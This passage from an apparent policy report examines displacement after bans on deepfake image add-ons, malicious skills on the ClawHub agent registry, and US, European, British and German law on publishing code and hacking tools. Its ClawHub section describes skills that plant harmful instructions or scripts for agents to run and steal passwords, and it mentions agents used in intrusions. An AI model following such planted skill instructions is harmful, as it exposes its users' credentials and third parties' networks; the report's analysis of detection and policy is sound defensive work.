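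CivArchive also depends on a mainstream host, Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced many of the archive's download links to 942 collections of files there, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could disrupt much of the archive by acting against those accounts. About 80% of the collections had a missing or empty description, which makes them harder for other users to notice and report. The most committed makers can avoid such hosts. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who says that one admired maker, because he is American, shares add-ons only by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers.

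*It Takes a Forum* also found that 4chan users mentioned models and other resources more often in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban. Some of Civitai's users may have moved there, but the increase was brief.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro made the most careful attempt to measure displacement. They studied three other sites after two events. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images, and a week later MrDeepfakes closed when a service provider dropped it. For each site, they combined activity in its other pornographic sections to estimate what would have happened without these events. One site's deepfake section then received about 737 more posts a week than estimated. A request board on 4chan received about 3,300 more, and 86% of its sampled threads asked for fake sexual images of someone. On the third site, posts tagged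 as AI-generated rose by about 103 a week, while posts tagged as fakes or celebrities showed no clear change.

The study concluded that the pressure mainly moved activity elsewhere. The results make a general collapse unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the closure caused the growth, partly because the study did not follow individual users. Activity on the first site began rising in mid-March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for much of late April. The comparison sections also contained ordinary pornography, so better image generators could have widened the gap even if no one moved from MrDeepfakes.

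Casual users also had alternatives that required no add-ons. One was Clothoff, a website that produces fake nudes from uploaded photos. Indicator, a publication that tracks online deception, reports that the site had 1.98 million visits in October 2025. That was more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025.

To tell whether a ban reduced use, researchers would need total downloads of the affected files before and after it, including copies on other sites. They would also need to know how many people kept making new add-ons, since archives of old ones don't cover new targets, such as a classmate. Add-ons for fictional characters, which Civitai did not ban, could serve as a comparison. The platforms hold most of these data. Current evidence suggests that removal did little to stop people who already knew what they wanted. It probably deterred some casual users and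 some makers, who lost their audience and tips, but nobody has measured how many.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Users of ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, were installing malicious skills they did not want, whereas the image sites were trying to stop people who wanted the banned files. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that a malicious skill can contain a harmful script for the agent to run or harmful instructions in the text the agent reads. An OpenClaw agent runs a skill's code with its own full permissions on the computer, so one malicious skill can reach passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, ClawHub at first had no automatic scanning and no way to verify where a skill came from.

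In February 2026, attackers in a campaign known as ClawHavoc posted fake productivity skills that installed password-stealing software. An early report from the security company Koi, cited in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), counted 341 malicious skills. *SkillGate* (2026) gives a later count of 1,184, about a fifth of the registry, and *SoK* puts the malicious share of ClawHub at 36.8%. But in a survey described in *SKILLLITE* (2026), researchers confirmed malicious behaviour in only 157 of the 98,380 skills they collected from public registries, or 0.16%.

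These shares are hard to compare. ClawHavoc hit ClawHub when the registry was still new. If the 1,184 skills were a fifth of its listings, it had about 6,000 then, and by 20 March it had more than 33,000. The survey covered more than one registry and counted only skills whose behaviour the researchers had confirmed. The 36.8% figure is so far above the others that it probably includes skills that were insecure but not malicious.

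OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many antivirus programs, scan published skills. VirusTotal compares each skill's digital fingerprint with its records, uses a language model to analyse what the skill would do, and repeats the scan daily. But attacks through skills continued. In June, CERT-EU, which handles computer emergencies for EU institutions, described a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that tricked developers and their agents into running malicious installation steps.

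In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) independently checked how well the scanning worked. By June, ClawHub had 65,175 listings and showed results from three scanners: VirusTotal, a language model, and a program that looks for suspicious patterns in a skill's files. Of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. The scanners disagreed on the other 23,702 flagged skills.

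Two reviewers with experience in software security then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language model had flagged about 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal about 25% and the pattern checker about 22%. The reviewers also had concerns about roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. They were looking for anything that deserved a closer look, a much broader category than malware. The sample came from only 276 skills that still matched copies archived in March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

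The language model also flagged nearly 23,000 ClawHub listings, far too many for people to check. It rated all but one of them as suspicious rather than malicious. If malicious skills were as rare on ClawHub as in the survey of 98,380 skills, only about 100 of its listings would be malicious.

User reviews could not make up for poor scanning, because about 78% of skills had no stars or comments. The registry also became harder to check from outside during the study, because a public archive of the skill files went offline and ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments.

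### Rules for attack-capable agents

ClawHub's scanning is mainly meant to protect the person who installs a skill. A skill that teaches an agent to break into someone else's network could work as advertised and do its user no harm. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers followed a rule that a sensitive capability alone did not justify flagging a skill. Hugging Face makes a similar distinction. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says in *Hugging Face* that the company has models scanned for code that could damage the downloader's device. It relies heavily on user reports to deal with abusive models.

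Platforms have a commercial reason to put protecting their users ahead of protecting third parties. Users who lose their passwords to a malicious skill may blame the registry and leave, while a third party who is attacked may never learn what tool the attacker used. Users are also easier to protect because they want to avoid the harm. A warning that a skill steals passwords will deter almost anyone, but saying that a skill can break into networks may attract an attacker.

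GitHub's exploit rules do not mention AI agents, so its permission for dual-use tools presumably covers a wrapper built for penetration testing. Its list of technical harms does not clearly include copying confidential files, as the intruders in Taiwan did. But GitHub treats npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, as a place for installing and running code rather than for research, so an attack tool on npm is harder to defend as research material.

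Hugging Face bars content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, according to a copy of its policy kept by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. The rule would cover a model made to write viruses, but perhaps not an agent that logs in with stolen passwords. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* notes that Hugging Face also reserves the right to act on new AI risks that its policy does not list. The company could therefore remove an attack agent without changing its rules. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its own infrastructure in July 2026.

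Hugging Face's ban on sexual images made without consent shows that a platform's rule may have little effect. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the watchdog AI Forensics tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing apps on the site, and seven undressed a woman in a picture when asked. Only 3% of the apps in a wider audit showed any sign of checking their output. A letter from Senator Margaret Wood Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites a report that Hugging Face considered it technically impossible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. AI Forensics then built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images. Even if Hugging Face is right about filtering, it could still run tests like this, because they don't require monitoring every user.

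The same approach would work less well for agent wrappers. Undressing a stranger is a narrow function that most image editors don't need, but attackers and ordinary programmers need much the same abilities from a wrapper. The coding wrapper mini-SWE-agent, for example, broke into Happe and Cito's practice network. A platform that rejected every wrapper able to do that would reject many useful ones, and which wrappers it rejected would change whenever a better model came out.

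A platform could more easily act against wrappers and skills whose authors openly promote them for crime. That would make these tools harder for casual users to find, but it would not affect general assistants such as OpenClaw and Hermes, which the attackers in Taiwan used.

The payment pressure that influenced Civitai would also have less effect on OpenClaw. Civitai sold memberships and image-generation credits, so losing card payments threatened its business. OpenClaw is free, and if its users pay anyone, they pay the model's host.

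## Laws against publishing code and designs

A file that one site removes can reappear on another, so governments have sometimes tried to outlaw publication. The fullest record comes from the United States, where officials and companies have fought publishers over encryption programs, DVD decryption code, hacking tools and files for printing guns. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". People write and read source code as text, but it also controls what a machine does, and judges have disagreed for 30 years about whether that function takes it outside the amendment's protection.

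### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government feared that foreign armies and terrorists would use strong encryption software to hide their communications, so it treated the software as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years over the export and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

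PGP remained available throughout. The export rules exempted printed matter, so Zimmermann's company later published the source code of a new version as a set of books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt a working program from them.

The prosecutors never tested their theory in court, but two professors did. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions that restated the code. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of the three. After he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code and the instructions.

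The Commerce Department took over the licensing of non-military encryption at the end of 1996 and kept the basic system. Posting a program online counted as exporting it unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners from getting it. A printed book containing the program needed no licence, but a floppy disk did. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

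In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Fletcher held for a two-to-one majority of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that this system was an unlawful prior restraint. A prior restraint blocks speech before it happens, often by requiring permission, and US courts rarely allow one. Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The system therefore restrained scientific expression, and it lacked the firm deadlines and court review that might have made it lawful.

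The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a how-to manual because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that expression does not lose its protection just because it is slightly functional. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not let the government require licenses for speech.

It helped Bernstein that his code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing part. It also helped that he had written it partly to mock the rules, which restricted encryption programs but not the common mathematical functions that anyone could use to build one. Fletcher took no position on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read.

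Her ruling lasted until September 1999, when Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook in print without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained the restricted software. The district court at first ruled against him. Internet Library, a site that summarises internet cases, quotes its view that people mostly export encryption software "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

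In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision in April 2000. Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians use a score that most people can't read. A court should consider what the code does only when deciding whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. Martin did not decide whether the export rules passed that test, and sent the case back because the Commerce Department had just changed them.

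The new rules, issued in January 2000, let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where to find it. That gave both professors most of what they wanted, and the Ninth Circuit never held its rehearing, so no appeals court gave a lasting ruling on whether the old controls were constitutional. How much the lawsuits contributed to the change is unclear, because software companies had also been lobbying hard against the old controls, which drove away foreign customers.

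US export controls on encryption affected American companies more than hobbyists. For years these companies sold deliberately weakened versions of their products abroad, while anyone with an internet connection could download the encryption program PGP.

### DVD decryption

Film studios encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying. In 1999 a program called DeCSS, which removed the encryption, appeared online. Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted it on the magazine's website. The studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans distributing tools for getting around copy protection.

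The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled against him in 2001 in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later case about printable guns, explains that the Second Circuit treated code differently depending on its audience. Code that communicates only with a computer is never speech, and code addressed to an ordinary user may or may not be. Code that one programmer shares with another is speech if a person can understand it, even if it is object code.

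Corley's posting therefore counted as speech, but he still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, the test Martin had described in *Junger*, under which the government can restrict speech to serve an important interest unrelated to the ideas expressed. It reasoned that the law applied to DeCSS because of what the program could make a computer do, regardless of what it might teach a reader. The law also lacked the main defect Fletcher had found in the encryption rules, because Corley had not needed permission to publish.

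The injunction stopped Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it, but many other sites had copies, and opponents of the ruling printed the code on T-shirts. As with encryption, the law worked better against companies. In 2004 the studios used it to drive 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in shops, out of business.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods their export laws should cover. In 2013 its members added to the list systems for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, meaning programs that defeat a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. They were mainly concerned about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

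Security researchers feared that the controls would cover much of their ordinary work. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may have to send that company a working exploit to prove it. Happe and colleagues recount how researchers, vendors and companies that run bug bounty programs objected between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to implement the controls as first written, and the members then narrowed them to allow harmless security work, including disclosing flaws. The EU applies its version through its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which has drawn similar criticism.

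None of this removed open attack tools from the internet. Wassenaar's general note on software exempts anything in the public domain, which it defines as software available without restrictions on passing it on. A hobbyist can therefore give an attack tool to everyone without a licence, though a company that sells a similar tool to a few foreign customers may need one. That exemption makes sense in a policy about surveillance companies, but it leaves the controls with little effect on community wrappers. The controls also apply only to software specially designed for intrusion, which would exclude Hermes and OpenClaw even if someone sold them.

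### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department demanded that it remove them, saying that posting them might count as exporting technical data about weapons without a licence. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times and posted them on other sites.

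Defense Distributed sued in 2015 over the government's demand that it take down its files for 3D-printed guns. A trial court and then an appeals court refused to let it publish the files while the case continued, but neither decided whether the demand was constitutional. The government settled in June 2018 and agreed to allow publication. After the settlement became public in July, several states persuaded a federal court in Seattle to block that part of it. The Commerce Department took over regulation of the files in 2020. It requires a licence to post printer-ready files online where foreigners can get them.

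In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed for publishing files for 3D-printing guns to the state's residents. The company took the files off its website but mailed them to customers on USB drives. In November, the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. California and Delaware have since passed their own restrictions on distributing such files.

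The company's challenge to the New Jersey law took more than seven years, partly because two federal appeals courts disagreed over whether it belonged in Texas or New Jersey. On 12 February 2026 Krause ruled for a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. She held that the First Amendment can apply to code, but that a court can't assume it does, because some code only performs a function. The person claiming protection has to show that the law burdens a use of the code that expresses or communicates ideas. To decide, a court should consider:

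- the technical form of the code, such as source or object code
- how people use it in practice
- who is communicating, and with whom or what
- what purpose the code has
- what, if anything, it communicates

Krause rejected Martin's comparison with a musical score. Playing or writing music is always expressive, she argued, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. The ability to communicate something is also not enough for free-speech protection. Robbing a bank would teach onlookers how to do it, but nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank. She thought some code might be more like an aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a technical product even though it contains information.

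The ruling went against Defense Distributed because its complaint did not explain which of its many files the law covered, what each did or how people used them. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those facts, but it declined. So the Third Circuit has not decided whether files for printing guns are speech, or whether the New Jersey law would be constitutional if they are. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling even improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code.

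Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores, argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the Third and Sixth Circuits contradict each other. A court in the Sixth assumes that source code is speech and then weighs its function, while in the Third the code's function can end the case at the start. The lawyers also cite a Florida federal court that found Krause's test persuasive two weeks later and denied temporary relief to another company, CTRLPew, for lack of similar facts. New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court requested a response in September and that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the Court had not decided whether to take the case. Defense Distributed won a separate case in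 August 2026, but it concerned gun parts, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026).

The files are still online. Blackman and Flores report that they were downloaded "millions" of times during the periods when the company published them openly, though that is the company's own figure. Since 2020 the company has screened visitors to its site and refused people abroad and New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence. The law has changed what this publisher does, but a New Jersey resident can still look for copies elsewhere.

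### The tests in plain words

These cases suggest that a US court examining a law against publishing wrappers would first ask whether the First Amendment applies. The answer may depend on where the case is heard, because each appeals court's rulings bind only the courts in its own region.

If the First Amendment applies, a law that requires permission before publication faces the strongest presumption of unconstitutionality. The government would need to give officials clear criteria and short deadlines, and let applicants go to court quickly. It could also try to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country. In *Bernstein*, the government did not argue that encryption code met that standard.

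A law that punishes people after they publish is easier to defend than one that blocks publication in advance. If the law targets ideas, the court applies strict scrutiny, so the government needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive means. If it targets what the code does, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, and the government must show that the harm is real, that the law will reduce it directly and materially, and that the law doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

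A criminal law must also be clear enough for an ordinary person to know what it forbids. Defense Distributed argued that the phrase "may be used" in the New Jersey law was too vague, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause disagreed. She read the law as covering a narrow class of digital models, and said a jury can decide, as a question of fact, whether a file can program a printer to make a gun.

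### How wrappers might fare

No court has ruled on whether an agent wrapper or a skill file is speech, so everything below is an argument from the older cases. The table gives a likely answer to the opening question of whether the First Amendment would apply.

| | Sixth Circuit (*Junger*) | Second Circuit (*Corley*) | Third Circuit (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose wrapper | Yes, as source code | Yes, when programmers share it | Probably, with evidence that people read and discuss the code |
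| Attack-specific wrapper | Yes, as source code | Yes, when programmers share it | Perhaps for research, less likely for a tool that people only run |
| Plain-text skill file | Probably, as ordinary writing | Yes for a human reader, unclear for an agent | Unclear |

A general-purpose wrapper such as OpenClaw has a good claim to be speech. Its developers publish the source code, and other programmers study it, criticise it and build on it. But most users probably install it without reading the code, and a court in the Third Circuit would ask which of these uses the law burdens. The developers would need to explain in detail how people use the code to communicate, which Defense Distributed did not do.

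A ban on general-purpose wrappers would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. The intrusions in Thailand and Taiwan would help the government show that the harm is real. It would have much more trouble showing that a ban would reduce the harm, because wrappers are easy to write and copies of the popular ones are already widespread. A ban would also deprive many people of a tool they use for email and programming.

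Such a ban might also be too vague. Krause could treat the New Jersey law as clear because a gun file's function is fixed, but what a wrapper can do depends on the model. A law against wrappers that "may be used" to break into computer networks might cover the coding tool mini-SWE-agent, which did so on a practice network. A wrapper like cochise improves when better models arrive, so it could be lawful when published and unlawful a year later, and its author probably would not have had fair notice. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by defining the banned wrappers by their design, such as whether they include ready-made exploits, but then the law would not cover general assistants.

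Licensing general-purpose wrappers would run into the problems that Fletcher identified. Happe and colleagues suggest that review boards assess how easily the most dangerous attack research could spread before anyone publishes it. A private university can require this of its own staff without raising a First Amendment issue. If the government required every programmer to get a board's approval, a court would probably treat that as a prior restraint, and the government would find it very hard to defend without strict deadlines and a right of appeal.

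A law against attack-specific wrappers would have a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. The closest precedent is DeCSS, which the Second Circuit let the government restrict because of its function. The court allowed this even though DeCSS also had lawful uses, such as playing a purchased disc on a Linux computer. Courts might likewise uphold restrictions on an attack wrapper despite its use in authorised penetration tests. Krause also remarked that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

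A ban on publishing attack wrappers would be easier to defend if it exempted defensive work and research. New Jersey allows people to distribute gun designs to licensed manufacturers, and lawmakers could similarly allow people to share attack wrappers with qualified testers. This exemption would be less workable for open-source projects, which have no practical way to publish code to everyone while keeping it from unqualified people. A researcher who releases a wrapper with a paper explaining how it works has a stronger free-speech claim than someone who sells the same program to customers who only run it. Prosecutors may also prefer to charge developers for how people use their code, as they did with the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, instead of defending a ban on publishing it.

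Skill files are the hardest case for these laws because a skill that consists only of written instructions looks like a manual, and US courts strongly protect manuals. The nearest precedent is Judge Fletcher's opinion on Snuffle. She thought the English version was, if anything, closer to the core of the First Amendment than the source code. Her opinion no longer binds anyone, but its reasoning is natural, and the government had conceded that recipes and how-to manuals are expressive.

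However, an agent also reads the skill and acts on it. Under *Corley*, communication with a computer is never speech. Krause's test likewise depends on whether a message is going to a person or a machine. If the user never opens the file, the skill works much like a program, and a court might compare it to an aeronautical chart that a pilot relies on without questioning. The same page could then be treated as speech or as a mere tool, depending on whether a person or an agent reads it.

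Fletcher's remark about spoken commands is the best answer to that argument. A model can follow almost any clear writing, including a textbook chapter or a forum post. If text lost its protection whenever a machine could act on it, hardly any technical writing would be protected. A court could avoid that result by asking why the author published the text and how people use it, which is roughly what Krause's test requires. The court might protect a tutorial on network security that an agent happens to follow, but not a file written only to make an agent attack a named target. Many skills also contain scripts, which a court could treat separately as code.

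In the 1990s, the exemption for print preserved some academic freedom while still making copying slightly harder, since someone had to scan or type in the pages. A current model can read a photograph of a printed page, so a ban on electronic skills that exempted printed ones would achieve almost nothing. Extending the ban to print would mean banning ordinary books.

### Outside the United States

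Other democracies give governments more power to restrict publication. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to share information, but it expressly allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as public safety and preventing crime. A European court would mainly consider whether a ban was proportionate, and whether code counts as speech would matter less, because a strong public interest can justify restricting even fully protected speech. A court could well uphold a ban on attack-specific wrappers. A ban on general-purpose wrappers would be harder to defend, for much the same reasons as in the United States, although no European court has decided either point.

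Some countries have made it a crime to possess digital files for making guns. In New South Wales, Australia, a person who possesses a digital blueprint for a gun without authorisation can face up to 14 years in prison under the Firearms Act. Canada criminalised possession in 2023, but only when the person intends to make or traffic in guns. A similar law on wrappers would have to require intent, as Canada's does, because millions of people may have a capable wrapper on their computers for innocent reasons.

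Differences between national laws also limit what any one country can achieve. Australia can prosecute a resident who downloads a gun design file but would struggle to make an American site delete it. An American ban on wrappers would leave developers abroad free to publish. Steinberger, an Austrian, needed no one in the United States to release OpenClaw except the company that hosted the code.

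## Offences and liability tied to purpose and use

A government can punish people who make, supply or run code for a harmful purpose, or who carry on when they know it is doing harm, without banning everyone from publishing it. The same program can then be lawful for one person and criminal for another, depending on the mental element of the offence, meaning the state of mind that prosecutors have to prove.

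### Hacking tools in British and German law

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, requires its members to outlaw making and distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime. According to the convention's official commentary, this wording will usually exclude dual-use tools. Britain and Germany worded their versions of the offence differently.

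The British offence is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006. Under the official text, *Computer misuse offences*, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a program intending that someone will use it for hacking. It is also a crime to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking, even without intending that use. The maximum sentence is two years. The section covers any program or data in electronic form, so it could apply to a skill file as well as a wrapper.

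The Act's wording on belief is the main risk for people who publish tools. If thousands of people download an attack tool, its author can be fairly sure that at least one of them will misuse it, and the Act doesn't say whether that makes misuse "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, says that mere suspicion is not enough. It tells prosecutors to consider whether the author developed the tool solely for crime, whether many people use it legitimately, and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. On this last factor, the guide contrasts sending a tool to a vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly, which counts against open-source authors because they post everything openly.

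Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code took effect in August 2007. The offence covers only programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes, and only when someone makes or passes on such a program in preparation for a crime. The maximum sentence was originally one year and is now two.

Germany's constitutional court distinguished a program's purpose from its suitability when it interpreted the country's hacking-tools offence in *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). Even a tool that is especially suitable for hacking falls outside the offence unless its developer meant it for crime. That intention must also show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Three people had challenged the law: the head of a penetration-testing company, a Berlin professor who taught with security tools such as the network scanner nmap, and a Linux user who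 had nmap on his computer. The court declined to take up their complaints because, as it read the law, none of them was at risk of prosecution.

The company director also used malware from dubious hacker forums. That malware probably did have a criminal purpose, but he wasn't preparing a crime, because his clients had agreed to the tests. The court worked from the view of most German legal scholars that someone prepares a crime if they expect that the program may be used for one and accept that result. This standard is fairly easy to meet, though prosecutors need concrete evidence that the person accepted the possible criminal use.

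The professor had heard that some students misused the tools he gave them, and he assumed a small share always would. This did not matter under German law, because nmap has no criminal purpose. Under British law, a prosecutor could ask whether he believed misuse was likely. The prosecutor would almost certainly drop the case, but the professor would be relying on the prosecutor's discretion rather than on the wording of the law.

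### How often prosecutors use these offences

The available figures are poor, but they don't suggest many cases against people who only made a tool. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) counted 422 prosecutions under the whole Computer Misuse Act over a decade. Between April 2020 and March 2025, 992 offences under the Act reached a first court hearing, according to an official parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament. Neither figure separates out section 3A. Dorset Police, one of the smaller English forces, recorded six offences of making, adapting or supplying hacking tools between 2019 and November 2025, and recorded offences don't always lead to charges. Germany's police statistics have long grouped section 202c with the hacking offences themselves.

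These counts also miss some cases in which hacking is part of another crime, such as blackmail. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act prosecutions*, a reply to a freedom of information request, explains that prosecutors normally charge only the other crime in such cases.

The guide for prosecutors summarises two cases that involved attack tools, and both defendants had also carried out attacks. One defendant, as a teenager, wrote a program for flooding websites with traffic, used it himself and sold it to others. It produced 1.7 million attacks. The Court of Appeal reduced his two-year sentence to 21 months. His purpose was easy to prove, so the case gives little idea of how a court would treat someone who had only published code.

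### Tornado Cash and the liability of maintainers

The best test so far of a maintainer's liability comes from cryptocurrency. Tornado Cash is a mixer. Users deposit coins into a shared pool and later withdraw them to a new address, which hides the connection between the deposit and the withdrawal. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. The developers never held the users' money, and in 2020 they gave up the ability to change the main contracts. But they continued to run a website that made the contracts easy to use.

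In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), investigators had concluded that people laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group. The $7 billion figure probably includes ordinary users' money, because prosecutors later put the criminal share at more than $1 billion.

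In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. Sanctions law allowed it to block property, and the court held that smart contracts nobody can change aren't property, according to Crypto Valley Journal. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. The ruling interpreted only the sanctions law and didn't give general immunity to self-running code or protect the people who wrote it.

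Criminal cases against the developers continued. A Dutch court had already convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions. Prosecutors had dropped their argument about licences before the trial, so to prove the unlicensed business charge they had to show that Storm knew the business was moving criminal money.

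Storm then asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him. At the hearing in April 2026, the defence argued that working on a mixer that never held its users' funds was lawful, and the prosecution argued that Storm had profited from money laundering, according to *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* by the crypto reporter yyctrader. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Failla had still not ruled by late August, when she set the retrial on the two unresolved charges for 26 April 2027. Those charges carry up to 40 years in prison. The existing conviction carries up to five, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm's position.

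The same group told the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power" to prosecute developers whose code other people misuse. This overstates the risk, because prosecutors had to prove knowledge, and their case relied heavily on the service that Storm and his partners kept running. But maintainers have some reason to worry, because anyone who runs a popular open tool will eventually hear that criminals use it. If a court treats that general awareness as knowledge, each news report could increase a maintainer's legal risk, even if the maintainer does nothing new. In February 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect code developers from prosecution.

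The case applies to wrappers only by analogy. Storm was convicted under a law about moving money, which has no counterpart for agents, and the United States has no general equivalent of section 3A. To charge a wrapper's developer with someone else's hacking, American prosecutors would normally have to show that the developer meant to help with it.

### Offences aimed at AI abuse tools

An offence is easier to define by purpose when the tool has almost no legitimate use. Williams and colleagues note that the UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included a new offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Possessing, making or supplying such a model would carry a maximum sentence of five years. The offence would cover an image-model add-on trained on abuse images, but not a general image model that somebody misuses. The government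 later proposed an exception so that approved organisations could test whether ordinary models can produce this material. The bill was still before the House of Lords in January 2026, when ministers promised to add an offence for tools that undress people in photographs.

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, instead punishes use by making it a federal crime to knowingly publish sexual images of an identifiable person without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not make it a crime to write or supply the software, so someone who makes an add-on for generating images of a real woman breaks it only if they also publish or threaten to publish the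 images.

The British approach would be hard to extend to hacking. A model's training data can show that someone built it to produce abuse images, but a wrapper's code rarely shows its purpose as clearly. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as the advertising that the German court mentioned.

### Four people and their exposure

No court has applied these offences to an agent wrapper. The table gives the likely position of four people under the two hacking-tool laws.

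| | UK section 3A | German section 202c |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a general wrapper | Very low risk | Not covered |
| Author of an attack-specific wrapper | Some risk if they post it openly and believe misuse is likely | Not covered unless the design or marketing shows a criminal purpose |
| Company running a hosted agent service | Depends on what it believes about its customers | Depends on the purpose of the software it runs |
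| User who directs an attack | Guilty of hacking itself | Guilty of hacking itself |

The maintainers of OpenClaw and Hermes must know by now that the intruders in Thailand and Taiwan used their software. That knowledge would be relevant under section 3A, but they should still avoid liability because their software has many legitimate users. Under the German law they would not need to rely on this, because neither project has a criminal purpose.

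In Britain, developers of attack-specific wrappers have an incentive to write less about misuse, because prosecutors could use what they write as evidence that they believed it was likely. Most papers in Happe and Cito's audit acknowledged that misuse was possible. This is a weaker claim than that misuse is likely, but a cautious lawyer might still advise an author to leave it out or shorten it. The safety reviews that Happe and colleagues want authors to publish would carry the same risk. Parliament could remove the incentive by barring prosecutors from using a published safety review as evidence of what its author believed.

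A company that hosts an agent service is in the position closest to Storm's. It runs the software itself, earns money from its customers, and may learn of particular crimes as they happen. Arguing for acquittal, Storm's lawyers cited a 2026 Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music over its network. That ruling would also help a host, since Cox kept serving customers after complaints about them. But it was a civil copyright case, and a criminal court may not follow it.

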